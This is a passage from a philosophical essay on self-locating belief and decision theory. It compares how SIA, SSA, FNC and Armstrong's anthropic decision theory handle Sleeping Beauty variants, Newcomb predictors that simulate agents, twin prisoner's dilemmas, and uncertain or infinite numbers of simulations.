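Seeing heads rules out only the world where both coins landed tails. The other three worlds remain equally likely, and the coins match in just one of them, so the rule gives 1/3 for a match. The obvious answer is 1/2, because one fair toss is no evidence of whether the other matches it. The rule also gives 1/3 if she sees tails. If the researchers then tell her the day, her credence returns to 1/2 whichever day it is. She can foresee this change while she is awake, with no memory loss in between.

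FNC gives almost 1/2 here if Beauty's experiences differ in other small ways, because the world with two heads gives her exact experience of seeing heads two chances to occur. If they do not differ, FNC gives 1/3 as well. Conitzer's example and Armstrong's objection thus both arise because a rule that depends only on whether anyone has certain evidence, not on how many people do, gives different answers depending on whether irrelevant details make copies distinguishable.

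With the coin-tossing predictor and K = $400, a causal reasoner who uses Meacham's rule makes the same choices as a causal halfer. It takes both boxes if the simulation is exact and one box if small details always distinguish the copies. The Dutch book above works against this reasoner too.

### Weighing copies instead of counting them

All these rules treat each copy as one agent, but it is not always clear what counts as one. Neal asks whether a simulation creates one conscious being or two if the computer running it performs every operation twice to correct hardware errors. A rule could avoid the question by giving each copy a weight, or measure. The weight might depend on how much hardware runs the copy. It might instead depend on description length, so that a copy has less weight the more information it takes to specify which part of the world it is. In the usual version, every additional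 bit halves the weight.

Suppose the real agent has weight 1 and the simulation has weight w. If an agent's credence is proportional to prior probability times weight, as in SIA, then with the coin-tossing predictor

Credence of being the simulation = w ÷ (2 + w)

A causal reasoner then takes one box when K/M is below w/2. This agrees with the best advance plan for all prizes only if w = 1, in which case the rule is SIA. At K = $400, the reasoner takes one box if w is above 0.8. If specifying the simulation takes one more bit than specifying the real agent, w is 1/2, so the reasoner takes both boxes.

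The rule can also make the reasoner cooperate too much. If duplicated hardware gives the simulation a weight of 2, the reasoner considers itself equally likely to be real or simulated. Like the agent that ignores the coin, it then takes one box at K = $600, although two-boxing is the better plan.

An agent might instead keep each world's prior probability and use the weights only to divide it up, as in SSA. The threshold for K/M is then w ÷ (2 + w). This matches the best plan only if the simulation has twice the weight of the real agent, and the required weight would change with the chance that the predictor simulates.

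There may be good reasons to weigh copies when asking how much experience a world contains, but they don't apply to the predictor. A simulation that performs each operation twice still makes one choice, and that choice determines once whether the box is filled. The theorem supporting SIA weights each position by how often a decision occurs there, and neither the hardware nor the description length affects that frequency.

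### Acting without self-locating credences

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) argues that probability is the wrong tool for deciding who one is, partly because bets cannot settle the dispute between SIA and SSA. His anthropic decision theory (ADT) uses only the ordinary probabilities of worlds, the agent's goals and the links between different agents' decisions.

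He calls such a connection a linking, and defines it as a restriction on which combinations of decisions the agents could reach, such as "we will both choose the same way". A linking is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. Identical agents who believe they will choose alike confirm that belief, but if they believed they would choose differently, they would still choose alike and be wrong. An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then chooses the act with the highest expected utility given that linking.

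With the coin-tossing predictor, a real ADT agent and its simulation accept that they will make the same choice. The expected gain from one-boxing is then M/2 − K, the same as for an evidential reasoner with SSA, so the choice always matches the best advance plan. How exact the simulation is does not matter as long as the two decisions are sure to match, so an ADT agent cooperates even when the simulation is a perfect duplicate, unlike a causal reasoner with FNC.

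A causal reasoner cannot simply adopt ADT. To calculate what to do, it needs a credence for each place it might be, and ADT supplies none. It also holds the other copy's choice fixed, while an ADT agent lets both choices vary together. Armstrong says that ADT resembles evidential decision theory more than causal decision theory, and that causal reasoners would not treat their decisions as linked merely because doing so led to cooperation. He adds that a common ancestor of the agents would want them all to treat their decisions as linked. A causal reasoner that can commit itself before the predictor scans it is in the ancestor's position, and could choose to become an ADT agent.

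ADT also shows how an agent's values can look like beliefs about probability. Armstrong supposes that Beauty can buy a coupon at each waking that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If all her profits go to a single cause, buying at price x has an expected value of

1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 1.5x

She should pay up to two thirds of a pound, as a causal thirder would. If she instead cares about her copies' average profit, the value is 1/2 − x and she should pay only up to 50 pence, as a causal halfer would. She doesn't assign a probability to being a particular copy in either case.

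Selfish agents may behave in either way, depending on what they count as themselves. Applying this to the predictor means dropping the assumption that a simulated agent wants the real agent's payoff. Suppose two possible agents are equally likely to be the real one, and each values only money that it will receive itself. On heads, only the real one exists. Armstrong calls an agent "physically" selfish if it places no value on a world in which only the other exists. Its expected gain from one-boxing is (M − 2K) ÷ 4, or $50 at K = $400, so it takes one box. A "psychologically" selfish agent also values the payoff of whoever exists on heads, so its expected gain is (M − 3K) ÷ 4, or −$50, and it takes both boxes. A selfish causal reasoner would take both boxes in either case, because one-boxing in a simulation gains the simulated agent nothing.

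ADT can handle agents that are not identical if some linking between their decisions is certain. In one of Armstrong's examples, each copy of Beauty independently has a 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour, which would make it worth an extra 5 pence to her. The copies can still be certain of making the same decision at any price below two thirds of a pound, or more than 5 pence above it. Armstrong sets aside linkings that are likely but not certain, so his theory gives no definite answer for an agent whose simulation usually, but not always, makes the same choice.

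## The case for setting credences by how strongly a prediction depends on the agent

The theorem that supports SIA covers only exact copies. A predictor might instead use a rough model of the agent or read the agent's genes, and a twin might reason in almost the same way as the agent.

Cooper and colleagues show that an agent who reasons causally in such a case can still hold self-locating credences that make the best plan acceptable, provided the other party's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy. In their most general construction, the credences depend on how strongly the other party responds to the agent, and nobody has to run a simulation.

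### The dependence function

Let p be the probability that the agent cooperates, which in Newcomb's problem means taking one box. For each policy p, a dependence function F gives the probability F(p) that a twin cooperates or a predictor fills the box. If the predictor runs one simulation and copies its choice, F(p) = p. For the predictor that is right three times in four, F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p, which is 75% for an agent that always takes one box and 25% for an agent that never does.

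The function describes what the agent should expect of others given its own policy, without specifying why the two are connected. It therefore applies to predictors that use genes or statistics, which the simulation argument could not cover. Cooper and colleagues call each part of the world that varies with the agent's policy a dependant. The real agent is also a dependant, usually with F(p) = p.

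### Replacing a twin with simulations

The simplest construction models a dependant as simulating the agent a fixed number of times and then following a fixed rule. Every copy in this model follows the agent's policy exactly, so SIA and the theorem for exact copies apply.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who have robbed a bank. Each can cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying. Theodora wakes twice and decides each time, but a drug stops her remembering the first awakening. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea decides once and cares only about her own payoff. She gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates.

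Theodora reasons much as Dorothea does but is more indecisive. At each awakening she cooperates with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This is 1/6 if Dorothea always defects and 5/6 if she always cooperates. Theodora would behave this way if, at each awakening, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and went against it with probability 1/6. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were seven copies of her, made up of the real Dorothea and three simulations at each of the two awakenings. SIA gives her credence 1/7 in being the real Dorothea and 6/7 in being one of the simulations.

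If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2 whatever Theodora does. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations at that awakening disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then raises Theodora's chance of cooperating by 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3. Dorothea gains 3 from this only if Theodora also cooperates at her other awakening, which has probability F(p). So

Causal gain from cooperating = (6/7) × 2p(1 − p) × (2/3) × F(p) × 3 − (1/7) × 2

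Her advance payoff is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². (The main text of the paper omits the square, but an appendix includes it.)

| Dorothea's chance p of cooperating | Theodora's chance at each awakening | Advance payoff | Causal gain from cooperating | Ratifiable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.17 | 2.08 | −0.29 | Yes |
| About 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.68 | 0 | Yes |
| About 0.88 | 0.81 | 2.19 | 0 | Yes |
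| 1 | 0.83 | 2.08 | −0.29 | No |

The best plan is to cooperate about 88% of the time, and the theorem guarantees that it is ratifiable. Always cooperating and always defecting have the same advance payoff, but only defecting is ratifiable, because one vote cannot change a unanimous majority. The worst plan, cooperating 36% of the time, is also ratifiable, because the payoff curve is flat at its minimum as well as its maximum.

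Such a model exists only for certain dependence functions. The chance that a set of simulations makes a particular series of choices is a product of p's and (1 − p)'s, and the dependant's rule multiplies each product by a probability, which can't be negative. Cooper and colleagues prove that an exact model exists if and only if F can be written as a polynomial of this kind, with no negative coefficients. Theodora's function passes despite its minus sign, because it equals

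(5/6)p³ + (5/2)p²(1 − p) + (1/2)p(1 − p)² + (1/6)(1 − p)³

The restriction to polynomials fits a result by Tewolde and colleagues, who show that finding the best plan for a forgetful player is equivalent to maximising a polynomial in the player's probabilities.

The function F(p) = 4p(1 − p) fails the test. It describes a partner who is certain to cooperate when the agent tosses a fair coin and certain to defect when the agent always makes the same choice. If N simulations all defect, the partner has to defect, since F(0) = 0. But N simulations of an agent that tosses a fair coin would all defect with probability 1/2^N, so the partner could not be certain to cooperate with that agent.

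### Twins that no fixed number of simulations can reproduce

In another version of the story, Dorothea takes a drug while deciding that has a 20% chance of making her choose at random. If she intends to cooperate with probability p, she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora cooperates at both awakenings with that same probability, so she cooperates at each one with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). Dorothea's advance payoff is 2 + (0.8p + 0.1), which is highest, at 2.9, if she plans to intend to cooperate every time (p = 1).

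A square root is not a polynomial, so no exact model exists. Theodora could come close by running N simulations and taking the square root of the share that cooperated, which estimates p. The approximation can be made as accurate as needed by increasing N. Cooper and colleagues prove that this works for every continuous dependence function, and that the best plans for the approximate problems approach those for the real one. With N simulations per awakening, Dorothea's causal gain from cooperating is about 0.8 ÷ (2N + 1). This is positive, so she cooperates once N is large enough.

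However, the approximations never settle on a credence that a person could hold. With 100 simulations per awakening, Dorothea is 99.5% sure that she is a simulation, and in the limit she gives zero credence to being herself rather than a simulation. Badly chosen approximations can also make any policy the limit of ratifiable ones, because if each approximation adds finer ripples to F, every ripple can create new ratifiable policies.

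Dorothea can avoid the limit by using a model that is accurate only near the policy she expects to follow, because checking whether that policy is ratifiable requires knowing only the effects of small departures from it. The number of simulations and the rule for using them may then vary with her policy. Her policy is evidence about which simulations to expect, but it doesn't cause Theodora to run those rather than others. Such a model exists exactly when F is differentiable, meaning it has a definite slope at every policy.

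For a Dorothea who expects to cooperate, one simulation per awakening is enough. Theodora cooperates with probability 95% if the simulation cooperates and 53% if it defects. These probabilities are chosen to match the value and slope of F at p = 1. There are three copies, so Dorothea has credence 1/3 in being herself and 2/3 in being a simulation. By cooperating, she loses 1.6 if she is herself and gains 1.2 if she is a simulation, for an expected gain of about 0.27.

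### Weights instead of simulations

By this stage the simulations are a calculating device, and the most general construction drops them. Cooper and colleagues call it generalised generalised thirding, after their name for SIA. A causal reasoner gives each dependant a weight r and supposes that, if it is that dependant, its choice is carried through imperfectly. The dependant cooperates with probability c₁ if the reasoner cooperates there and with probability c₀ if the reasoner defects. With two possible acts, their definition comes to two conditions:

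r × (c₁ − c₀) = slope of F at p

p × c₁ + (1 − p) × c₀ = F(p)

The agent's credence that it is at a place is then proportional to the weight of the dependant who acts there times the expected number of times that dependant acts there. An exact copy has slope 1, and it can also have weight 1, with every choice carried through perfectly. If all the dependants are exact copies with weight 1, the rule is the same as SIA.

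For the predictor that is right three times in four, the slope is 0.5. A weight of 1 satisfies both conditions if one-boxing makes the predictor fill the box with probability 75% and two-boxing with probability 25%. The real agent also has weight 1, so the reasoner gives credence 1/2 to being the prediction:

Causal gain from one-boxing = (1/2) × (0.75 − 0.25) × M − (1/2) × K = M/4 − K/2

This is positive exactly when K/M is below 1/2, as the best plan requires. The reasoner reaches the right verdict without knowing whether the predictor tossed a coin and ran a simulation or used some other method.

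The weight of 1 is one choice among many, since any weight is allowed if it is large enough to keep the carried-through probabilities between 0 and 1. The table shows three options for a reasoner that expects to take one box, with M at $1,000. In each, the predictor fills the box with probability 75% if the reasoner takes one box.

| Weight of the prediction | Chance of a full box if the reasoner two-boxes there | Credence in being the prediction | Gain from one-boxing at K = $400 | Gain from one-boxing at K = $600 |
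| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/3 | 0% | 40% | +$60 | −$60 |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | +$50 | −$50 |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | +$33 | −$33 |

A larger weight makes the reasoner more confident that it is the prediction and less confident that its choice as the prediction makes a difference, and these two changes cancel. In every row, the gain is the advance gain of M/2 − K divided by the total weight of the prediction and the real agent.

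The general proof is similar to the one for exact copies. A small shift in the agent's policy moves each dependant in proportion to the slope of its dependence function F, so that slope is the weight given to the difference the agent's choice would make there. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the same test for ratifiable policies holds for any differentiable dependence function, so every best plan is ratifiable.

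The drugged Dorothea can give herself weight 1, with her choice carried through at 90% or 10%, and give Theodora weight 2. Theodora acts twice, so Dorothea's credence in being herself is 1 ÷ (1 + 2 × 2) = 1/5. Her causal gain from cooperating is (4/5) × 0.6 − (1/5) × 1.6 = 0.16. Cooper and colleagues get 1/6 for both the credence and the gain because they give Dorothea a weight of 0.8 and treat her choice as carried through perfectly. Those two assumptions together meet their definition only when p is 1/2, but both calculations favor cooperating.

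Cooper and colleagues considered and rejected a seemingly simpler method, which leaves out the weights and applies F directly to the act. Under this method, the indecisive Theodora cooperates with probability F(1) = 5/6 if the act is to cooperate and F(0) = 1/6 if it is to defect. With credence 1/3 in being herself and 2/3 in being Theodora, Dorothea would then see a gain of about 0.41 from cooperating when she expected to follow the best plan, and would abandon it. This happens because the direct method uses the average slope of F, which is 2/3, while the slope at the best plan is only about 0.41.

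The weights are also more than relabeled simulation counts. Cooper and colleagues describe a function whose slope is 2 at p = 1/2, where a weight of 2 is enough. No model that averages two simulations or fewer can match this function, because each of the two would have to determine the outcome alone, which is impossible when they disagree.

### Sudden jumps and shared coins

All of these constructions need F to be continuous, and Cooper and colleagues prove that some such restriction is unavoidable. In their example, an agent receives a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor poisoned the wine if it predicted that the agent would drink it with any probability above zero. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100, and not drinking 0, so the best plan is never to drink.

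Suppose the agent expects to follow that plan. If it is the real agent, the wine is good and drinking it would gain 1. If it is the prediction, its choice makes no difference, since the real agent won't drink the wine anyway. Any nonzero credence in being real therefore gives a causal reasoner a reason to drink, so the best plan is not ratifiable.

The proof rules out every theory of self-locating beliefs that meets two modest requirements. First, if an exact copy of the agent might exist, the agent must give some credence to being that copy, and must think that choosing an act in that situation makes the copy more likely to perform it. Second, the agent must give no credence to situations that have zero probability under its own policy. An agent could save the plan by believing that the wine in front of it might be poisoned, but it would have to believe this while certain that it never drinks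 and that the predictor knows it never drinks.

The difficulty comes from the jump at zero. If the predictor instead ran 100 simulations and poisoned the wine if the agent drank in any of them, F would be a polynomial of the permitted kind. The best plan would be to drink about once in 20,000 times, and a causal reasoner with SIA could accept it. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) distinguishes between simulating a single sampled choice and simulating a whole mixed strategy, which reveals its probabilities. Only a predictor that simulates the whole mixed strategy could respond with certainty to a tiny probability of drinking. Such a predictor is conceivable if the agent is a program whose code it can read.

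Small jumps also cause trouble. Suppose two copies of the agent each follow its policy rounded down to the nearest thousandth. Between these steps, a slight change of policy doesn't affect either copy. Cooper and colleagues prove that any theory that accepts the best plan in this problem, whatever the payoffs, must also accept every policy that mixes the two acts. Such a theory gives the agent almost no guidance.

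The other condition, that the copies randomise independently, carries over from the theorem for exact copies. Cooper and colleagues show why it is still needed with a variant of the "adversarial offer", a case from *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) where a causal reasoner willingly loses money. An agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. The predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box the simulation doesn't take. If the simulation takes neither, the predictor chooses a box at random.

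If the agent and the simulation toss separate coins to choose a box, the agent finds the money half the time and makes 50 cents on average. Tossing a coin is then the best plan and the only ratifiable one. If they share a coin, they always make the same choice and any box the agent pays for is empty, so the best plan is to take neither. But that plan isn't ratifiable, because an agent that expects its simulation to take neither box thinks each contains $3 with probability 1/2, and would pay $1 for one. Dropping the demand for ratifiability doesn't help. Whatever the agent believes about the simulation, the box the simulation is less likely to take has at least an even chance of holding the money, so the agent expects to profit by buying it.

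### Whether the beliefs are built to fit the verdict

One can object that a causal reasoner who wants to follow the best plan is simply adopting whatever view of its own location makes that plan acceptable. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a forum post, objects to a similar move by some evidential reasoners, who give up SIA because combining it with evidential decision theory leaves them open to Dutch books and double-counting. The post argues that there is no reason for a person's rules for forming beliefs to depend on their principles of choice. If that is right, a causal reasoner is no more justified than an evidential one in changing its credences to suit its decision theory.

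Cooper and colleagues do hold the beliefs to some standards. They bar credences that depend on the payoffs, and they reject beliefs in impossible situations, even though such beliefs would rescue the best plan in the poisoned wine case. They would not have run into an impossibility theorem if they had been willing to accept any belief that gave the verdict they wanted.

SIA meets these standards because it has some support that doesn't depend on decisions. The prince who finds Sleeping Beauty awake reaches the credences SIA gives by ordinary updating, with nothing at stake. When a predictor is known to run simulations, a reasoner that uses SIA counts the agents in its position, and its agreement with the best plan follows from that count.

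Generalised generalised thirding has no comparable support, because it hardly constrains the credences. The drugged Dorothea could give herself credence 1/5 of being Dorothea under one permitted pair of weights and 1/2 under another. Every weight above the minimum is allowed, so she could choose any credence strictly between 0 and 1, and nothing in her evidence favours one over the others. Cooper and colleagues point out that the theory strictly needs a rule for choosing the weights, but they don't need to supply one for their theorem, which holds for all permitted weights. A rule of always using the smallest weight would settle the credence, but it would still be derived from the slope of F.

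The weights also don't help Dorothea choose, because she has to know F and its slope to calculate them, and anyone who knows F and the payoffs can work out the best plan directly. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory does something close to this, without using self-locating credences, for agents whose decisions are certain to match.

Cooper and colleagues suggest one independent reason for such beliefs. Whether an agent identifies with something might depend only on how that thing behaves. If so, an agent could treat a prediction that is sure to match its choice as an exact copy of itself, even if the predictor never ran a simulation. This is plausible for a detailed model of the agent's reasoning, but harder to accept when the agent has plain evidence of who it is. In a twin prisoner's dilemma where the twins wear differently coloured shoes, the best plan is ratifiable only if each twin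 gives some credence to being the other twin, even though she can see from her shoes that she isn't.

The smoking lesion is an even harder case for the idea. Let M be the value of not having the lesion and K the pleasure of smoking. Suppose that a person's chance of being free of the lesion is 0.25 + 0.5p, where p is the probability that they abstain, and that this holds even after they take their own cravings into account. This is the same dependence function as for the predictor that is right three times in four. With a weight of 1, a causal reasoner would give credence 1/2 to being whatever determines the lesion, and would give up smoking whenever K is below M/2. Most people who accept causal decision theory do so partly because it implies that the smoker should smoke. If they adopted these credences, they would one-box with every sufficiently accurate predictor, but lose a main reason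 for preferring their theory to evidential decision theory.

In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) argues that no assignment of purely self-locating credences is rationally compelling, and that in practice such credences only encode a person's goals. If she is right, the objection fails, because there was no correct credence for Dorothea's arbitrary weights to distort. But the simulation argument was meant to give a causal reasoner a new reason to cooperate, which is the real chance that its choice causes the money to be there. Credences that only encode the goal of following the best plan can't supply that reason. A causal reasoner has it when it suspects it is in a simulation, but not when the predictor reads its genes.

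## Uncertainty about the number of simulations

A causal reasoner may have good reason to think that a predictor simulates people, but not know how many simulations it runs of each person. SIA and SSA give the same credence of being simulated when the reasoner knows this number, but can give very different credences when it doesn't. The difference affects the choice only if the number of simulations is related to how much the choice can achieve. We assume here that SSA's reference class contains only the agents who face the boxes. The next section considers observers outside the problem.

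### From a known number to a random one

If the predictor is certain to run n simulations, both principles divide credence equally among n + 1 agents, which makes the credence in being a simulation n ÷ (n + 1).

Now let the number be a random variable N, which may be zero, and write E for the average over its possible values. SIA compares the expected number of simulated agents, E[N], with the one real agent. SSA works out the credence for each possible number separately and then averages the results:

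SIA credence of being simulated = E[N] ÷ (1 + E[N])

SSA credence of being simulated = E[N ÷ (N + 1)]

The SSA credence is never the larger of the two. The fraction N ÷ (N + 1) is 0 with no simulations, 1/2 with one, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three, so each extra simulation raises it by less than the one before. The fraction is therefore a concave function of N, and the average of a concave function is at most its value at the average (Jensen's inequality). The two credences are equal only if N is certain.

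For example, suppose the predictor runs either 1 simulation or 99, with equal chance. The expected number is 50, so under SIA the agent's credence that it is simulated is 50/51, or about 0.98. Under SSA it is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 99/100 = 0.745. If the larger number were 9,999, the SIA credence would rise to 0.9998. The SSA credence would stay just below 0.75, because SSA would still assign probability 1/2 to the world with one simulation, where the agent is as likely to be real as simulated.

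These differences come from how each side weights the worlds, not from a mistake in probability theory on either side. They affect what an agent would learn by finding out that it was real. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (Barlow, 2024) sets up problems where the outcome of an experiment affects how many observers it has, and compares the main approaches within the standard axioms of probability.

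Thomas (2024) argues in *Simulation Expectation* that the odds of being simulated are at least as high as the ratio of simulated to real people that one should expect assuming one is real. This expected ratio can be high even if there are almost certainly no simulations, since a small chance of an enormous number is enough. In the predictor's case, every world contains exactly one real agent, so the odds equal the expected ratio under both rules.

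Under SIA, an agent that learned it was real would still think 1 and 99 simulations equally likely. Its expected ratio is therefore 50, which matches its 50 to 1 odds of being simulated. A halfer that learned it was real would become 98% confident that the predictor had run only one simulation, because a random draw from a hundred agents rarely picks the real one. Its expected ratio is therefore only about 2.9, which matches its odds of being simulated, 0.745 to 0.255. Lewis accepted the same shift for Sleeping Beauty when she learns that it is Monday.

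### Being simulated and being pivotal

A high credence of being simulated doesn't by itself favour one-boxing, as the majority vote in Neal's example showed. Suppose that just one of the simulations decides whether the predictor fills the box, and that the agent can't tell which. The others are idle: the predictor runs them and ignores what they choose. A causal reasoner then takes one box when

K ÷ M < [credence of being the pivotal simulation] ÷ [credence of being real]

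With 1 or 99 simulations, every world contains one pivotal simulation and one real agent, so an agent has equal credence in being either. Each credence is 1/51 under SIA and 0.255 under SSA. Both reasoners take one box whenever M is larger than K, despite their very different credences of being simulated. With the standard prizes, the halfer, who uses SSA, expects to gain about $254,700 by taking one box, against $19,600 for the SIA reasoner, because the halfer has a lower credence of being an idle simulation, whose choice has no effect.

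The rules give different choices once the predictor might not simulate at all. Let q be 0.01, M $1,000,000 and K $1,000. With probability 1%, the predictor runs n simulations and copies the choice of one of them. Otherwise it runs none, and fills the box or leaves it empty without regard to the agent. Planning to one-box gains qM − K = $9,000 in advance, whatever n is. The causal gains at the boxes are:

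Gain under SIA = (qM − K) ÷ (1 + qn)

Gain under SSA = [qM − K × (1 + n(1 − q))] ÷ (n + 1)

| Simulations n | SIA: simulated | SIA: pivotal | SIA: gain from one-boxing | SSA: simulated | SSA: pivotal | SSA: gain from one-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.99% | 0.99% | $8,911 | 0.50% | 0.50% | $4,005 |
| 9 | 8.3% | 0.92% | $8,257 | 0.90% | 0.10% | $9 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.91% | $8,182 | 0.91% | 0.09% | −$82 |
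| 100 | 50% | 0.50% | $4,500 | 0.99% | 0.01% | −$891 |

A causal reasoner with SIA takes one box for any number of simulations. With SSA, it takes one box for up to nine simulations and both boxes for ten or more. The tenth simulation has no effect on anybody's money, but adding it makes the SSA reasoner stop cooperating, even though the reasoner becomes slightly more confident that it is simulated.

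Under SIA, two effects of adding an idle simulation cancel. It lowers the chance that a simulated agent is the pivotal one, but raises the credence of the world where the predictor simulates. The credence of being pivotal is q ÷ (1 + qn) and the credence of being real is 1 ÷ (1 + qn), so their ratio is always q. Under SSA, the simulating world can never have more than 1% of the credence, however many agents it contains. Adding simulations splits that 1% among more agents, so the credence of being pivotal falls while the credence of being real stays at about 99%.

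Cooper and colleagues also point out that a predictor could run an extra simulation and ignore it without changing its behaviour, so the number of simulations in their models is partly arbitrary. They prove that this doesn't matter if the agent uses SIA, because every model of the same predictor leads to the same ratifiable policies. A halfer, however, would have to find out how many simulations the predictor ran and ignored, and a predictor could add some deliberately, as a later section discusses.

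A halfer might reply, correctly, that its choice is less likely to matter when there are more idle copies. This also holds under SIA: in the table, the agent's credence of being pivotal falls from 0.99% to 0.50%. But a causal reasoner must also consider the probability that one-boxing costs K, which under SIA falls in the same proportion.

In these examples SSA makes the reasoner cooperate too little. SSA can also make the reasoner cooperate too much, if the idle simulations are in the world where the predictor copies no simulation. Suppose that with probability 1% the predictor runs one simulation and copies it, and that otherwise it runs 99 simulations and ignores them all when it fills the box. Let K be $100,000. Planning to one-box loses $90,000 on average compared with planning to two-box. A halfer gives credence 0.5% to being pivotal and only 1.49% to being real, because the 99 idle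 copies take up most of the credence in the more likely world. One-boxing then seems to gain 0.005 × $1,000,000 − 0.0149 × $100,000 = $3,510. A causal reasoner with SIA calculates a loss of about $909 and takes both boxes.

Whether SSA leads to too much or too little cooperation therefore depends on which world contains the extra agents. If the predictor is certain to simulate and the number of simulations is known, SSA causes no distortion. The gain is (M − K) ÷ (n + 1) under both rules, and adding idle simulations cannot change its sign.

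### A second simulation only when the first is inconclusive

A predictor may also decide how many simulations to run as it goes along. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* (Drescher, 2022) discusses this for a version in which the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. In this version, the predictor has to find out how the agent would respond to a full box and to an empty one.

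The predictor could run two simulations, one with the box full and one with it empty. Drescher also describes a scheme that may need only one. The predictor first simulates the agent seeing either a full or an empty box. It stops if the simulation takes one box after seeing the million, or both boxes after seeing that the million isn't there. Otherwise, it runs a second simulation with the other arrangement.

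Suppose that the agent always takes one box and that the predictor is equally likely to start with either arrangement. The predictor needs one simulation if it starts with the full box and two if it starts with the empty box. Counting the real agent, there are two positions in the first world and three in the second. Under SIA all five are equally likely and three are simulated, so the credence of being simulated is 3/5. Under SSA it is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 7/12. The general formulas give the same figures, with an expected number of simulations of 1.5. When the predictor always runs both simulations, n ÷ (n + 1) gives 2/3, which is Drescher's figure under either rule.

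But these credences suit an agent that hasn't yet looked at the boxes, whereas Drescher assigns the five positions to one that already sees the million. When the predictor runs two simulations, it shows them different arrangements, so an agent looking at a full box can be only one of them. That leaves four positions, one simulated and one real in each world. SIA and SSA then both give a credence of 1/2 of being simulated, so their divergence disappears before the agent has to act. The same correction applies when the predictor always runs both simulations, where the credence falls from 2/3 to 1/2 once the agent looks.

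Taking one box is clearly the better choice in any case. No prediction would be right about an agent that takes one box when it sees an empty box and both boxes when it sees a full one, so the predictor needs a default for such an agent. Drescher finds it most natural to leave the box empty. With that default, a simulated agent that sees a full box earns the real agent $1,000,000 by taking one box, provided it expects to one-box everywhere else. A real agent loses $1,000 by doing the same. The causal gain is again $499,500.

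With this predictor, unlike the earlier ones, the agent's policy affects how many copies there are. An agent that takes one box if it sees the million, and both boxes otherwise, always passes the first test, so the predictor never runs a second. Before looking, the agent would have credence 1/2 that it is being simulated, under both rules. Conitzer's guarantee that a causal reasoner with SIA will find the best plan requires that the agent's acts don't affect how often it faces a choice, so the guarantee doesn't apply here.

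### When the expected number is infinite

SIA can fail to assign probabilities when the expected number of simulations is infinite, a problem SSA avoids. Take the earlier predictor that runs two, four, eight or more simulations with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. SIA weights each possibility by its probability times the number of agents, which gives 1 + 1/2 for two simulations, 1 + 1/4 for four and 1 + 1/8 for eight. Each of these infinitely many weights is larger than 1, so no rescaling can make them add up to 1.

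SSA has no difficulty with the same predictor. Its credence of being simulated is

1/3 + 1/5 + 1/9 + 1/17 + … ≈ 0.764

We can see what goes wrong with SIA by limiting the predictor's hardware. If the predictor can run at most 1,024 simulations (2 to the power 10), the expected number is 11 and the agent's SIA credence that it is real is 1/12. If the limit is 2 to the power 100, that credence is 1/102. As the limit rises, the agent approaches certainty that it is simulated. Its SSA credence that it is simulated is 0.764 with either limit.

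The philosopher Jacob Ross used this distribution in a version of Sleeping Beauty to argue that SIA conflicts with countable additivity, the axiom that credences in separate hypotheses, even infinitely many, must add up to the credence that one of them is true. If Beauty gives every possible number of wakings the same credence, the total is either zero or infinite, but it should be 1 because one of the numbers must be right. Ross also argued that the usual reasons for answering 1/3 in the original problem commit a person to the general rule. In a later paper, *All roads lead to violations of countable additivity*, he rejects one attempt to avoid the conflict and connects its failure with the principle of indifference, which tells Beauty to treat indistinguishable wakings as equally likely.

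Weatherson (2013), in *Ross on Sleeping Beauty*, agrees that the general rule has serious problems but defends 1/3 with two weaker principles instead. Beauty's credences about the coin should match its objective chances on the assumption that this is her first waking, and also on the assumption that this is her last. If she wakes once on heads and twice on tails, these principles make all three wakings equally likely. If she wakes three times on tails, they don't determine her credence in the middle waking. She may give 1/5 to the heads waking, 1/5 each to Monday and Wednesday on tails, and 2/5 to Tuesday on tails, whereas SIA would give 1/4 to each.

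This freedom can lead a causal reasoner to choose wrongly. Suppose that on tails the predictor runs two simulations before the real agent chooses, and copies only the later one. On heads it runs none and fills the box at random. Let M be $1,000 and K be $600, so that two-boxing is the better plan by $100. An agent with the permitted credences above assigns 2/5 to being pivotal and 2/5 to being real, so it calculates a gain of $160 from one-boxing and takes one box. With SIA it would calculate a loss of $50. Weatherson wanted only to defend an answer to the original problem, but an agent that wants its choices to match the best plan needs the general rule, at least when the expected number of simulations is finite.

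Another reply is that the infinite case can't arise. *To sleep, perchance to have indiscriminable collocated awakenings* points out that nobody could carry out Ross's experiment in a world where people face a steady risk of death. It also argues that giving up countable additivity doesn't solve the problem, because a large group of agents who violate it can be led into bets that are certain to lose the group money. A predictor is similarly limited by energy and hardware, which makes the SIA credence finite. But the credence still depends heavily on events that are almost impossible. Raising the limit from 2^10 to 2^100 simulations changes what the predictor does in fewer than one round in a thousand, yet it reduces the credence of being real from 8.3% to 1%.

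The same paper argues that halfers also face a problem in such worlds. Beauty must serve a sentence with an infinite expected number of wakings. Two groups of scientists have each worked out a number for her without revealing it, and she has chosen to serve one group's number. A judge offers to halve her sentence if she switches to the other group, and she accepts. Her original group then reveals its number, and the judge lets her switch back if she serves twice that number. Any finite sentence is better than an infinite expected one, so she accepts again and ends up with double her original sentence.

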